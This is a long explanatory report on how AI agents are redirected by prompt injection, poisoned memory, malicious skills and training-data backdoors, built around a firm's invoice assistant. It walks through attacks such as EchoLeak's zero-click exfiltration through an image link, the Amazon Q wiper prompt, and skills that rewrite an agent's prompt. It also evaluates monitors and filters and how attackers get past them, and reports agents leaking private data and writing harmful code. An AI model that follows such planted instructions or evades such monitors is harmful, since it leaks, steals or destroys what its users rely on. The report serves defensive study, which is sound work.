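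How far it travels depends on the number of connections as well. If each poisoned agent writes to *k* others, and each of those adopts the change and passes it on with probability *q*, then one poisoned agent produces on average:

*R* = *k* × *q*

new ones. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for infections. If *q* were 0.2, an agent that wrote to three others would poison 0.6 on average and the change would tend to die out, while one that wrote to eight would poison 1.6 and the change would tend to spread. These numbers are invented, and *q* probably varies a lot with the task, since agents mostly act on poisoned notes that are relevant to their work. But a firm can reduce *k* without knowing *q*, by letting fewer agents write to each other's memory.

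### Instruction files and skills

Many coding agents read a file of standing instructions whenever they start work in a project. Users can also download skills, which are folders containing a text file of instructions for a particular job, usually called SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent sees each skill's name and description, and reads the full instructions when a task calls for them. A hostile instruction in one of these files can therefore affect every later task that uses that file. Any scripts in a skill typically run with all the permissions of the user who installed it.

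In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries. An automatic scan flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolation, with fake passwords as bait, and two researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed that 157 skills were malicious, or about 1 in 600 of those examined. One actor had made more than half of the malicious skills.

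That count is a lower bound. The researchers checked 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, and 1.9% were attacks that became apparent only after several sessions. If the rest resembled this sample, the tests missed about 80 more. Most of the sample also contained triggers that the 60-second test had not activated.

Most of the malicious material was written in English rather than code. Of the 632 flaws that Liu and colleagues found in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md. But most of the skills were not designed to give the agent a new objective. Only 24 of the 157 contained explicit instructions for the agent to override its existing ones. Many more downloaded and ran outside code, often to steal passwords and keys.

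Other counts vary widely. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills in a collection of about 150,000, including 262 in three registries that had their own security checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 in one registry, ClawHub, or roughly a fifth of its skills. The difference probably comes from a few attackers who uploaded skills in bulk. *MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes the 703 malicious ClawHub skills it analysed to a few large campaigns, so a registry's percentage may reflect one attacker's persistence more than the risk of a typical download.

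Two cases in *MalSkillBench* involve lasting changes to the agent. In one, a skill kept itself running through the agent's own start-up features, whereas ordinary malware would use the operating system's. In the other, two skills described the agent as an autonomous, "sovereign" being, and a script rewrote the agent's prompt to match. Deleting such a skill might not restore the old prompt, so the user would have to check the prompt separately. Registries removed all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but removal from a registry does not by itself delete copies people have already installed.

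A checksum works better for an instruction file than for memory, because the file should rarely change. If someone edits the furniture maker's own instruction file, it will no longer match the recorded checksum. If the file was already hostile when the firm downloaded it, a matching checksum will only show that the file is unchanged.

Attackers can also supply clean code and have the agent alter it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI*, left the scripts of ordinary skills untouched but added instructions to SKILL.md that presented a harmful edit as a routine set-up step. A scan of the scripts at download would find nothing, because the agent adds the harmful code later. The attack's average success rate across twelve kinds of harm ranged from 18.7% to 43.7%, depending on the model. A second checksum after the first run would reveal the edit, though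 perhaps too late to prevent the harm. Making the skill's files read-only reduced the success rate to zero. This blocks edits to the skill, but not instructions that tell the agent to do harm with its other tools.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker with no access to an agent may still be able to influence the text its model learns from, because developers take much of that text from the public web. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts this text better. If nonsense always follows a certain phrase in some documents, the model can learn to produce nonsense after that phrase. The attacker changes the weights by changing the training data, without altering any code.

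In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure.

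Poisoning the model took 250 documents at every size, even though larger models learn from more clean text, and 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest's. An attacker would therefore need a certain number of documents rather than a percentage of the training data, so the attack doesn't get harder as training data grows.

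Two smaller experiments suggest that the pattern isn't specific to gibberish. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German at the trigger. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

The study does not cover several steps between a poisoned document and a harmful agent. After this first stage of training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive that, and the earlier studies they cite are inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether 250 documents could teach an agent something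 complicated, such as taking a particular harmful action in a particular setting. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size. That is plausible but goes beyond the sizes tested, the largest of which was small by current standards.

### Backdoors and secret loyalties

Someone who controls the training process, such as an employee or an intruder, can add a backdoor more directly and choose any trigger. If the invoice assistant ran on such a model, it might prepare correct payments for years and change an account number only when an invoice contained a certain product code. The firm's tests would miss this unless a tester happened to use the code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker can require two triggers at once, such as a type of software and the name of a company, to make accidental discovery even less likely.

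They also describe a more ambitious attack, a secret loyalty, in which the model serves one party's interests in many situations without waiting for a trigger. Such a model would have to work out for itself what would help that party and when to hide it. The evidence for these possibilities is very uneven:

| Behaviour | Status |
|---|---|
| Gibberish or a change of language after a trigger | Shown in experiments, before safety training |
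| Answers to harmful requests after a trigger | Shown by poisoning the data for fine-tuning |
| Weaker safeguards in a commercial model | Banerjee and Aarne report one case from 2025, in which a researcher planted text in public code that DeepSeek R1 used for training |
| Subtle security flaws in software for one country's companies | A fictional scenario set in 2028 |
| A secret loyalty without a trigger | Argued to be possible in future |

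In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne considered basic backdoors feasible, but thought that models lacked the intelligence and situational awareness needed for a secret loyalty. Models have improved a great deal since, so this judgement is weak evidence about the newest ones. But even if a newer model were capable of a secret loyalty, someone would still have to train it into the model and get it past the developer's tests.

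### Why clean source code is not enough

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a program can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. The trick uses the compiler, which translates source code for the computer:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the system's login program, it adds a secret password.
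2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into any new version of itself.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the installed compiler still inserts the secret password into the login program, and inserts both changes into every new compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from code they don't trust, because they also depend on the tools that process it and on whoever made those tools.

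A model's weights are like the compiled program in this story. An auditor could read every line of the code that trains and runs the model and find nothing wrong. A checksum of the weights would show whether someone had changed them after training, but it wouldn't reveal poison that came from the training data, because the developer has no clean version to compare with.

A model's weights are harder to inspect than Thompson's compiler. An expert can, with patience, read a compiled program and find the extra password, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and list everything it will do. However, the auditor of a model can also look for the poisoned documents, which still exist if the developer kept the training data. Finding 250 of them among billions of words is hard without knowing the trigger, but a developer who learns the trigger from an incident could search for it, remove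 the documents and train again. Unlike Thompson's compiler, poisoned weights don't copy themselves into the next model, although they might pass on some of the poisoned behavior if the developer trains that model on the old one's output.

The furniture maker can't do any of this because it has neither the model's weights nor the training data. It can read its assistant's notes and delete the assistant's skills, but for the rest it has to rely on the company that trained the model.

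## What can a redirected agent leak, corrupt or stop?

A redirected agent can leak what it can both read and send out, corrupt what it can change, and stop work that people rely on it to do. If an email gives the invoice assistant a new objective, the furniture maker loses something only when the assistant acts on that objective, and it can act only through its permissions. The firm's settings therefore largely determine how large a loss the attacker can cause, whichever kind the attacker chooses.

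The same method of attack can serve very different goals. When Chen and colleagues used skills to make agents add harmful code, the success rates for the two strongest commercial models varied enormously between the twelve kinds of harm, as these six show:

| Harm | Property | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send data to a remote server | Confidentiality | 20% | 0% |
| Collect passwords and keys from settings | Confidentiality | 36% | 12% |
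| Add malicious records to a database | Integrity | 40% | 32% |
| Delete local files | Integrity | 32% | 46% |
| Use the processor for the attacker's work | Availability | 64% | 4% |
| Slow the skill down | Availability | 80% | 82% |

Sonnet 4.6 never wrote the code to send data to a remote server, but it had the highest rate of any model tested for writing code that slowed the skill down. Someone who tested it only for data theft would have thought it very safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents find it easier to add simple code, such as a loop that wastes time. Safety training probably matters too, because code that sends files to a stranger looks more suspicious than code that runs slowly. Each rate comes from only 50 skills, so small differences between them mean little.

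### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an agent, an outsider needs a way to instruct it, something worth stealing and a way to get it out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives this combination its name. Simon Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", and the trifecta consists of three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
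- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data to the attacker

The invoice assistant has all three: it can read contracts and bank details, it reads email from anyone, and it can send replies. If it read only messages from the firm's own staff, a stranger would have no easy way to instruct it. If it couldn't communicate with outsiders, it might still follow a stranger's instruction to look up a contract, but the contract would stay inside the firm.

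Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that combines the three. That was a fair description of many products in 2025, but the most resistant models now withstand nearly all single attempts. The trifecta is more useful for describing what an attacker can steal when an attempt succeeds. It covers only theft, and an agent with no way to send data out can still corrupt the firm's records or waste its money.

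External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise, because an agent doesn't need an email tool for it. Willison points out that any web request can carry stolen information, including a request to load an image or one made when the user clicks a link. One connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code, had the whole trifecta. It could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish proposed changes where the attacker could see them. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), has acknowledged a report that its coding assistant could leak secrets through DNS, the system that computers use to look up web addresses. Looking up an address that contains a secret sends the secret out, even if the program never opens the page.

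### EchoLeak, from email to leak

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their firm's emails, files and chats. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, discovered it, and its full account is Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. In general terms, the attack worked as follows:

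1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that seemed to address the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft's detector for prompt injection missed them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched the firm's data and added the email to its context, along with internal material. To make this more likely, the researchers had written a long email with sections on many common office topics.
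3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. A filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
5. The employee's browser tried to load the image. Copilot's page allowed images only from approved addresses, so the attacker's link went through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service requested the attacker's address, and the information arrived with the request.

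The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen at most a broken image. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a firm that looked only at its list of tools might have concluded that the third part of the trifecta was missing.

Steps 1, 4 and 5 got past ordinary software protections, while step 3 changed what the agent was trying to do. Ravia calls this change an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach what it can't reach itself, which is essentially Hardy's confused deputy.

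Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of attackers turning prompt injection into concrete data theft in a production system. That is an overstatement, because researchers demonstrated the attack on a live product with no known victims, and Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had shown similar leaks since April 2023. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in Copilot itself, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack required the user to click a link, and EchoLeak's main advance was removing that step.

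**Was integrity lost?** People who assessed EchoLeak disagreed about this. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the official ratings:

| Assessor | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | High | Low | None | 9.3 |
| US National Vulnerability Database | High | None | None | 7.5 |

Aim Labs, by contrast, describes "the complete compromise of Copilot data integrity". (Integrity accounts for only part of the gap between the two scores. Microsoft also judged that the flaw affected systems beyond the one that contained it, and the national database did not.)

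An integrity rating of "none" is defensible if integrity covers only stored data, since the attack altered no files. Under NIST's broader definition, Copilot lost integrity in step 3, when it began serving the attacker's objective and before any information had left the firm. The severity ratings reflect the leak but little of the change of intent that caused it.

Similar attacks worked on other products. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail account. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer and at their firm might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence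 of a campaign against real users. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a later demonstration on Antigravity, Google's coding program. A poisoned guide on a web page led the agent to collect passwords and code, then send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser.

### Leaks through a permitted channel

In EchoLeak, the information left through a channel that nobody had intended for it, but an agent can also leak information through a channel it is allowed to use. The furniture maker lets its assistant email suppliers about bills, so the assistant's permissions don't stop it from telling one timber merchant what another charges.

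The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with such a message. Despite its name, the theory is about privacy, so it belongs under confidentiality in the triad. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that information should be collected and shared in ways that suit the context and follow its norms. For example, *Privacy*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that many patients wouldn't mind if their doctor shared their health records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

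The theory describes a flow of information by five features. Two emails from the invoice assistant might compare like this:

| Feature | Proper flow | Improper flow |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information concerns | Timber merchant | Timber merchant |
| Sender | Invoice assistant | Invoice assistant |
| Recipient | Timber merchant | Competing merchant |
| Type of information | Agreed price | Agreed price |
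| Terms on which it passes | To settle a bill | To settle a different bill |

The assistant uses the same tool and login for both emails. Marking the price as secret wouldn't distinguish them either, because the merchant is allowed to receive its own price. The assistant has to know who the recipient is and what that person should learn.

Agents often disclose information they shouldn't, even when nobody is attacking them. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated office tasks. In each task, the agent retrieved four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see, then wrote a message. Depending on the model, the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases.

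DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Grok-3 passed on 95% of the necessary items but disclosed something sensitive in half of its messages. Across models and message types, conveying more was moderately correlated with leaking more (*r* = 0.40). GPT-5 conveyed nearly as much as Grok-3 and broke the norms in 27.8% of cases, so a model can leak less without withholding much more of what the recipient needs. Leaks were more common in messages to a superior than in messages to staff, and generally less common in messages outside the company. The models seem to adjust roughly to which recipients call for caution, but not to what each recipient may know.

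*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), a study of newer models, also found frequent leaks. It gave 12 agents 936 tasks involving applications such as email, documents and calendars. In one, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was asked to send a hiring manager an update about a candidate and included details of the candidate's background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software.

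These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because Guo and colleagues chose wording likely to make an agent overshare, such as a request for a self-contained briefing. None of the requests was for protected information, and the agents could have finished every task without it. Language models, rather than people, judged which disclosures were inappropriate, though they had to agree from three points of view and check each case against a privacy policy.

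The agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. A card number is sensitive almost anywhere, but whether a preference is sensitive depends on who receives it. The same is true of a supplier's agreed price, so the furniture maker can't assume that an agent that protects card numbers will also protect that price.

Agents also disclose information through their actions. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a study by Roh and colleagues in which web agents on live shopping sites overshared through actions, such as clicks and page visits, five times as often as through text. An agent that filters a shop's products by a medical condition reveals the condition to the shop, even if it never types a message.

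No attacker redirected the agent in any of these leaks, though they still count as intent drift if the agent breaks a limit its principals set. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by making an improper flow of information look proper. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes attacks that manipulate the context until the attacker's goal seems appropriate under the norms the model can identify. For example, a thief could write to the invoice assistant claiming to be the firm's new auditor and ask for the supplier contracts. Auditors do receive contracts, so the assistant would have to find out whether the sender was really the auditor.

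### Altered records, payments and code

A leak is hard to undo because nobody can make the recipient forget what was leaked. Altered information is easier to correct, but people and programs keep using it until somebody finds out that it is wrong.

A redirected agent can cause harm without changing any record. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which injected text made a model give a false summary, repeat information the attacker had supplied or hide a source from the user. If the invoice assistant wrongly reported that a supplier had cancelled a bill, the clerk might mistakenly leave the payment out of Friday's run, even though the invoice, register and payment system were all correct.

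**Records.** When an agent can write to a database, its false entries look the same as genuine ones. Someone may use one to order stock or prepare a tax return, which spreads the error to places the agent could never reach. A backup helps only if the firm knows roughly when the false entries began, and restoring it means re-entering all the genuine entries made since the backup.

**Payments.** A stolen payment can leave the accounts looking normal. If the assistant drafts the £4,180 payment with the thief's account number, the supplier's name, the amount and the invoice number are still correct. Once the clerk releases it, the books balance and list the timber merchant as paid. The firm still owes the merchant £4,180, so unless it recovers the stolen money, it will pay £8,360 in total.

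**Messages.** Vassilev and colleagues also describe how a malicious email could make an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. If the recipients use assistants too, the attack could spread from one firm to the next. Checking the sender would not stop it, because the messages would come from the firm's real account.

**Code.** A redirected coding agent can add a flaw to a program that other people later run with their own permissions, on computers the agent never had access to. An attacker can also change a program so that it gives an agent a harmful objective, as happened to Amazon's coding extension in July 2025.

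The Amazon Q Developer extension connects Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, to Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon's build system held an access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

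SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the planted instructions gave Amazon's assistant the goal of wiping the user's computer and deleting the user's resources in Amazon's cloud. The code was supposed to start the assistant with these instructions when the user opened the extension.

According to AWS, the malicious code reached users but changed no services or customer systems, because a syntax error kept it from running properly. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that the wiper was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, the attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release, and it failed because of a flaw in the attacker's own code.

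If the code had worked, the assistant might still have refused, or deleted only some of the files. The number of people at risk is unclear, because the 964,000 installations SC Media mentions cover every version since the extension's launch, not just version 1.84.0.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, rates the flaw 4.0 out of 10, with a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality or availability. That seems reasonable for code that didn't work. If it had worked, the attacker's change to the extension would have changed the assistant's objective, and the assistant could then have deleted files its users needed.

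### Delay, disabled tools and deletion

An attacker who wants to stop an agent doesn't need to crash it. Vassilev and colleagues describe three techniques that use indirect injection:

| Technique | What the planted text does | Possible effect on the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consuming tasks | Gives the model long or repetitive work to do before it answers | The drafts aren't ready for Friday |
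| Disabled capabilities | Tells the model that it may not use a certain tool | The assistant stops looking up suppliers |
| Disrupted output | Makes the model write output that other software can't use | The payment system rejects the drafts |

In one version of the last technique, the model replaces letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, so a supplier's name looks normal to a person but no longer matches the register. In another, the model begins its answer with a marker that normally ends a text, so the user receives an empty answer. These were all proofs of concept, and Vassilev and colleagues cite the same earlier paper for each.

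Disabling a tool can also lead to a loss of integrity. If a thief sends an email falsely claiming that the supplier register is out of service, the assistant may copy the account number from the invoice instead. Bishop's bank fraud worked similarly, since the merchants relied on a false balance only after losing contact with the main server.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can lengthen that reasoning by planting a puzzle or a demand for repeated checks. Models generate tokens one at a time, so ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times as long. The final answer may still be correct, in which case the user notices only a delay and perhaps a larger bill.

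An injected instruction that makes an agent take extra turns can increase a task's cost more than its duration, because the model rereads its context at every turn. Suppose a task normally takes 10 equal turns and the instruction adds another 30. The task then takes about four times as long, but the model reads about 15 times as much. A firm that watches only for delays could miss much of the added cost, especially if the agent works overnight.

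Chen and colleagues found that agents can readily add code that slows a skill down, with a success rate of 82% for Sonnet 4.6. This rate measures how often the agent wrote such code, not how long a user would have had to wait. A delay of two seconds and a delay of two hours would both count as successes, but only the longer one would make the furniture maker's drafts late.

Deleting data damages both integrity and availability. The U.S. Code includes improper destruction under integrity, as do Chen and colleagues, but people who need a deleted file also lose access to it, which is a failure of availability. A delay ends when someone stops the agent, but a deleted file stays lost unless there is another copy. An agent with permission to delete both files and their backups could therefore do far more lasting harm than one that only causes delays.

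### One email, three goals

Suppose the invoice assistant reads one email from a stranger while preparing the payments due this week, and the email succeeds in changing its objective. The stranger might be a competitor who wants the timber merchant's prices, a thief who wants the £4,180, or someone with a grudge who wants to disrupt Friday's payment run. The damage in each case depends on a different permission:

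| Attacker's goal | What the assistant does | Permission that matters most | Damage under the present permissions | Damage with a broader permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the merchant's prices | Searches the mailbox and replies with the prices | Sending email to outsiders | Prices and other letters leak | With access to all the firm's files, designs and staff records leak too |
| Steal the payment | Puts the thief's account number in the draft | Preparing payments | The firm loses £4,180 if the clerk releases the draft | If the assistant can release money, the thief can take many payments without the clerk |
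| Disrupt the payment run | Carries out pointless checks | Running for as long as it likes | Late drafts and a larger bill | If the assistant can delete emails, the clerk may have no invoices to work from |

In every row, the assistant first stops pursuing the clerk's objective within the finance manager's rules and starts pursuing the stranger's. That is already a loss of integrity in the agent's behaviour, even though the prices are still private, the register is still correct and the clerk can still use the system. Only the action the assistant takes next causes a leak, a wrong payment or a delay.

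A loss can also begin without redirection. The assistant might share too much by mistake, or a forged invoice might deceive it while it is still trying to pay genuine bills. When an agent is redirected, however, the redirection always comes first, and the firm has further chances to limit the damage at the later steps.

A simple calculation shows how much these chances can be worth. Let *r* be the probability that the email redirects the assistant, *u* the probability that nobody stops the resulting action, and *s* the size of the loss. The expected loss is:

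*L* = *r* × *u* × *s*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *r* is 2% and the clerk notices nine out of ten wrong account numbers, so *u* is 0.1. With £4,180 at stake, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × £4,180, or about £8 per email. If the assistant can release money itself, the week's payments come to £60,000, and the clerk no longer checks anything, then *u* is 1 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 1 × £60,000, or £1,200. The expected loss is higher even though the email is just as likely to fool the model in both cases.

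Preparing drafts is therefore less dangerous than it looks, as long as the clerk really checks them on Friday and rejects any that are wrong. Sending email may be more dangerous than it looks, because nobody reviews the assistant's replies before they go out, and the clerk can't recall a price list once a competitor has received it.

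## How well can the model and its monitors resist or notice redirection?

Training, filters and monitors stop most known injections, but none is guaranteed to work, and attackers who adapt to a particular defence have usually got past it. In the formula for the invoice assistant's expected loss, *L* = *r* × *u* × *s*, a defence can lower *r*, the chance that an email redirects the assistant, or *u*, the chance that nobody stops the resulting action. Many defences do this with a language model or a smaller classifier, which the attacker can also try to fool because it has to judge text the attacker wrote.

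### How the defences work

In spotlighting, the program marks outside text as untrusted, and the developer's instructions tell the model not to take orders from it. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Both are easy to add because they don't change the model, but the model can still ignore the marks.

Developers can also train the model to give some sources more weight. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists system messages, developers, users and material found online as sources of instructions, and describes training models to prioritise the most trusted ones. Willison, in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, explains that the original 2024 method trains a model to check whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the goals of a higher-ranking one, so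 the model can still follow a lower-ranking instruction, such as a recipe, when it supports those goals.

StruQ takes a stricter approach, in which a program puts instructions and data into separate channels and the developer fine-tunes the model to follow only instructions from the instruction channel. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that do the authorised task over responses that obey an injection. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a copy of the original model receives the same input without the injection and scores every token the trained model writes with the injection present. This trains the model to respond as if the injection weren't there. Ideally, the invoice assistant would then prepare the same draft whether or not the thief's email was in the mailbox.

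Filters process text before the model reads it. A classifier such as PIGuard labels each text as an injection or not, and the program withholds any text labeled as an injection. DataFilter instead rewrites the text, using the user's request to decide what to cut.

Monitors check what the agent does. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from the user's messages and stores them as the user's tasks.
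2. It also extracts the instructions in tool results and in the agent's own plans and tool calls.
3. It gives each of these a score *s*(*e*, *t*) between 0 and 1 for how much instruction *e* contributes to the user's task *t*.
4. If the scores for an instruction add up to zero over all the user's tasks, the shield warns the agent. If the instruction is a tool call, the shield also blocks it.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Task Shield cut the success rate of one standard attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 50.1%. But Task Shield accepts any instruction that contributes even slightly to any task, so it has much the same gap as Siu and colleagues' formula and might let the thief's account number through.

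AlignmentCheck has a language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and compare them with the user's request to look for signs of a hijacked goal. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the assistant still tries to draft a payment when its only job is to summarise emails, the instruction to pay probably came from an email. Unlike TaskTracker, these monitors don't need the model's activations, so a firm can use them with a commercial model.

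### Checking an agent against its profile

Task Shield, AlignmentCheck and MELON use the user's current request as their reference for detecting redirection. Copty and colleagues tested whether the Intent Profile, which records an agent's standing purpose and limits, is a better reference.

The dataset needed examples in which the right label depends on the agent. For each of 1,000 candidates, the agent, action, difficulty and label (benign, out of scope, abusive or malicious) were fixed before GPT-5.4 wrote the policies and conversations to match. Automatic checks and a second model, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, rejected 113 candidates, leaving 887 samples across 35 agents. Of these, 185 were malicious, and 81 of the malicious samples hid the attack in material such as a tool result. A manual review of 100 samples found 98 correctly labelled.

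**Sorting requests before the agent acts.** DeepSeek V4-Pro sorted the samples into the four classes, with different amounts of information about the agent. The measure was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of samples given a label that deserve it) with recall *R* (the share of samples in the class that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average over the four classes, so each class counts equally.

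| Information given to the classifier | Macro-F1 | Malicious | Abusive | Out of scope | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interaction only | 43% | 41% | 70% | 2% | 60% |
| Interaction, policies and agent settings | 45% | 50% | 57% | 8% | 64% |
| Interaction and Intent Profile | 79% | 72% | 86% | 76% | 82% |

The raw policies and settings added only two points, while the profile extracted from them added another 34 (95% confidence interval 29.5 to 39). Most of the improvement on out-of-scope requests came from samples that the classifier had previously labeled benign. PIGuard, which checks only for attack text, scored 36.8% on the simpler task of separating malicious samples from the rest, compared with 72% for the classifier with the profile.

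Surprisingly, the summary helped much more than the documents it was based on. A clear list of limits is probably easier to apply than several pages of policy. But MAI-Thinking-1 appears to have both written the profiles and chosen which samples to keep, so the samples it kept may suit its reading of the policies. The policies were also short synthetic texts, and a real firm's rules would be messier.

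**Detecting attacks that worked.** The second experiment used AgentDojo, which Copty and colleagues did not help build. They ran its four agents on GPT-4o with no defence, against eleven kinds of injection, and got 10,536 usable runs. They checked the state of the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether each attack had achieved its whole goal, and 2,480 had. Four monitors, also using GPT-4o, then scored every run.

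The main measure was AUROC, here for telling successful attacks from all other runs. The other columns show what happens if the monitor raises an alarm at every score above 0.5:

| Monitor | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run only | 0.843 | 65.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |
| Record and agent settings | 0.897 | 68.4% | 91.4% | 78.2% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 95.9% | 91.2% | 93.5% |
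| Record and Intent Profile | 0.949 | 75.9% | 93.3% | 83.8% |

The monitor with the profile ranked the runs best, but AlignmentCheck did much better at the 0.5 threshold. Precision and recall imply that the profile monitor raised roughly 735 false alarms at that threshold and AlignmentCheck about 97. A higher threshold would reduce the profile monitor's false alarms, and Copty and colleagues report that it was particularly strong at low false-alarm rates. They therefore treat AUROC as the fairer comparison, since 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing to each monitor. (AlignmentCheck normally answers yes or no, and they modified it to give a score.)

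Only 97 of the runs contained no attack. Nearly all the "other" runs were failed attacks, so the experiment shows how well the monitors distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. It provides very little evidence about how often they would interrupt ordinary work. Even a monitor that raised no false alarms in 97 ordinary runs could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 3%.

**Changing what the agent reads.** In the third experiment, a model used the profile to rewrite or block the request, the earlier conversation and the tool results before the agent saw them. GPT-5.6 Luna simulated the agent's response to each of the 887 samples, and another model judged it. A response counted as a success if it fully carried out a benign request or fully refused any other kind:

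| Protection | Average | Benign | Out of scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 97% | 49% | 85% | 44% |
| DataFilter | 78% | 90% | 67% | 90% | 66% |
| Rewriting with the profile | 85% | 91% | 85% | 96% | 66% |

The seven-point advantage over DataFilter came almost entirely from out-of-scope and abusive requests. The two tied on malicious samples, each failing a third of the time. A simpler alternative, adding the profile to the system prompt, averaged 83%, compared with 80% and 81% for two other ways of strengthening the prompt. A profile therefore looks most useful for keeping an agent to its job, for example by stopping the invoice assistant from planning the clerk's holiday, and these results give little reason to expect better protection against the thief.

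All three experiments also assume that the policies and settings behind the profile are authentic. If someone added a false rule to the furniture maker's payment policy, the profile would include it, and a monitor would approve the wrong draft and might flag the correct one. The firm would have to control who can edit those documents as carefully as it controls the payment system. It would also have to update the profile whenever the rules changed. Copty and colleagues note, however, that extraction, the resource-intensive step, runs only once per agent between changes.

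### What happens when attackers adapt

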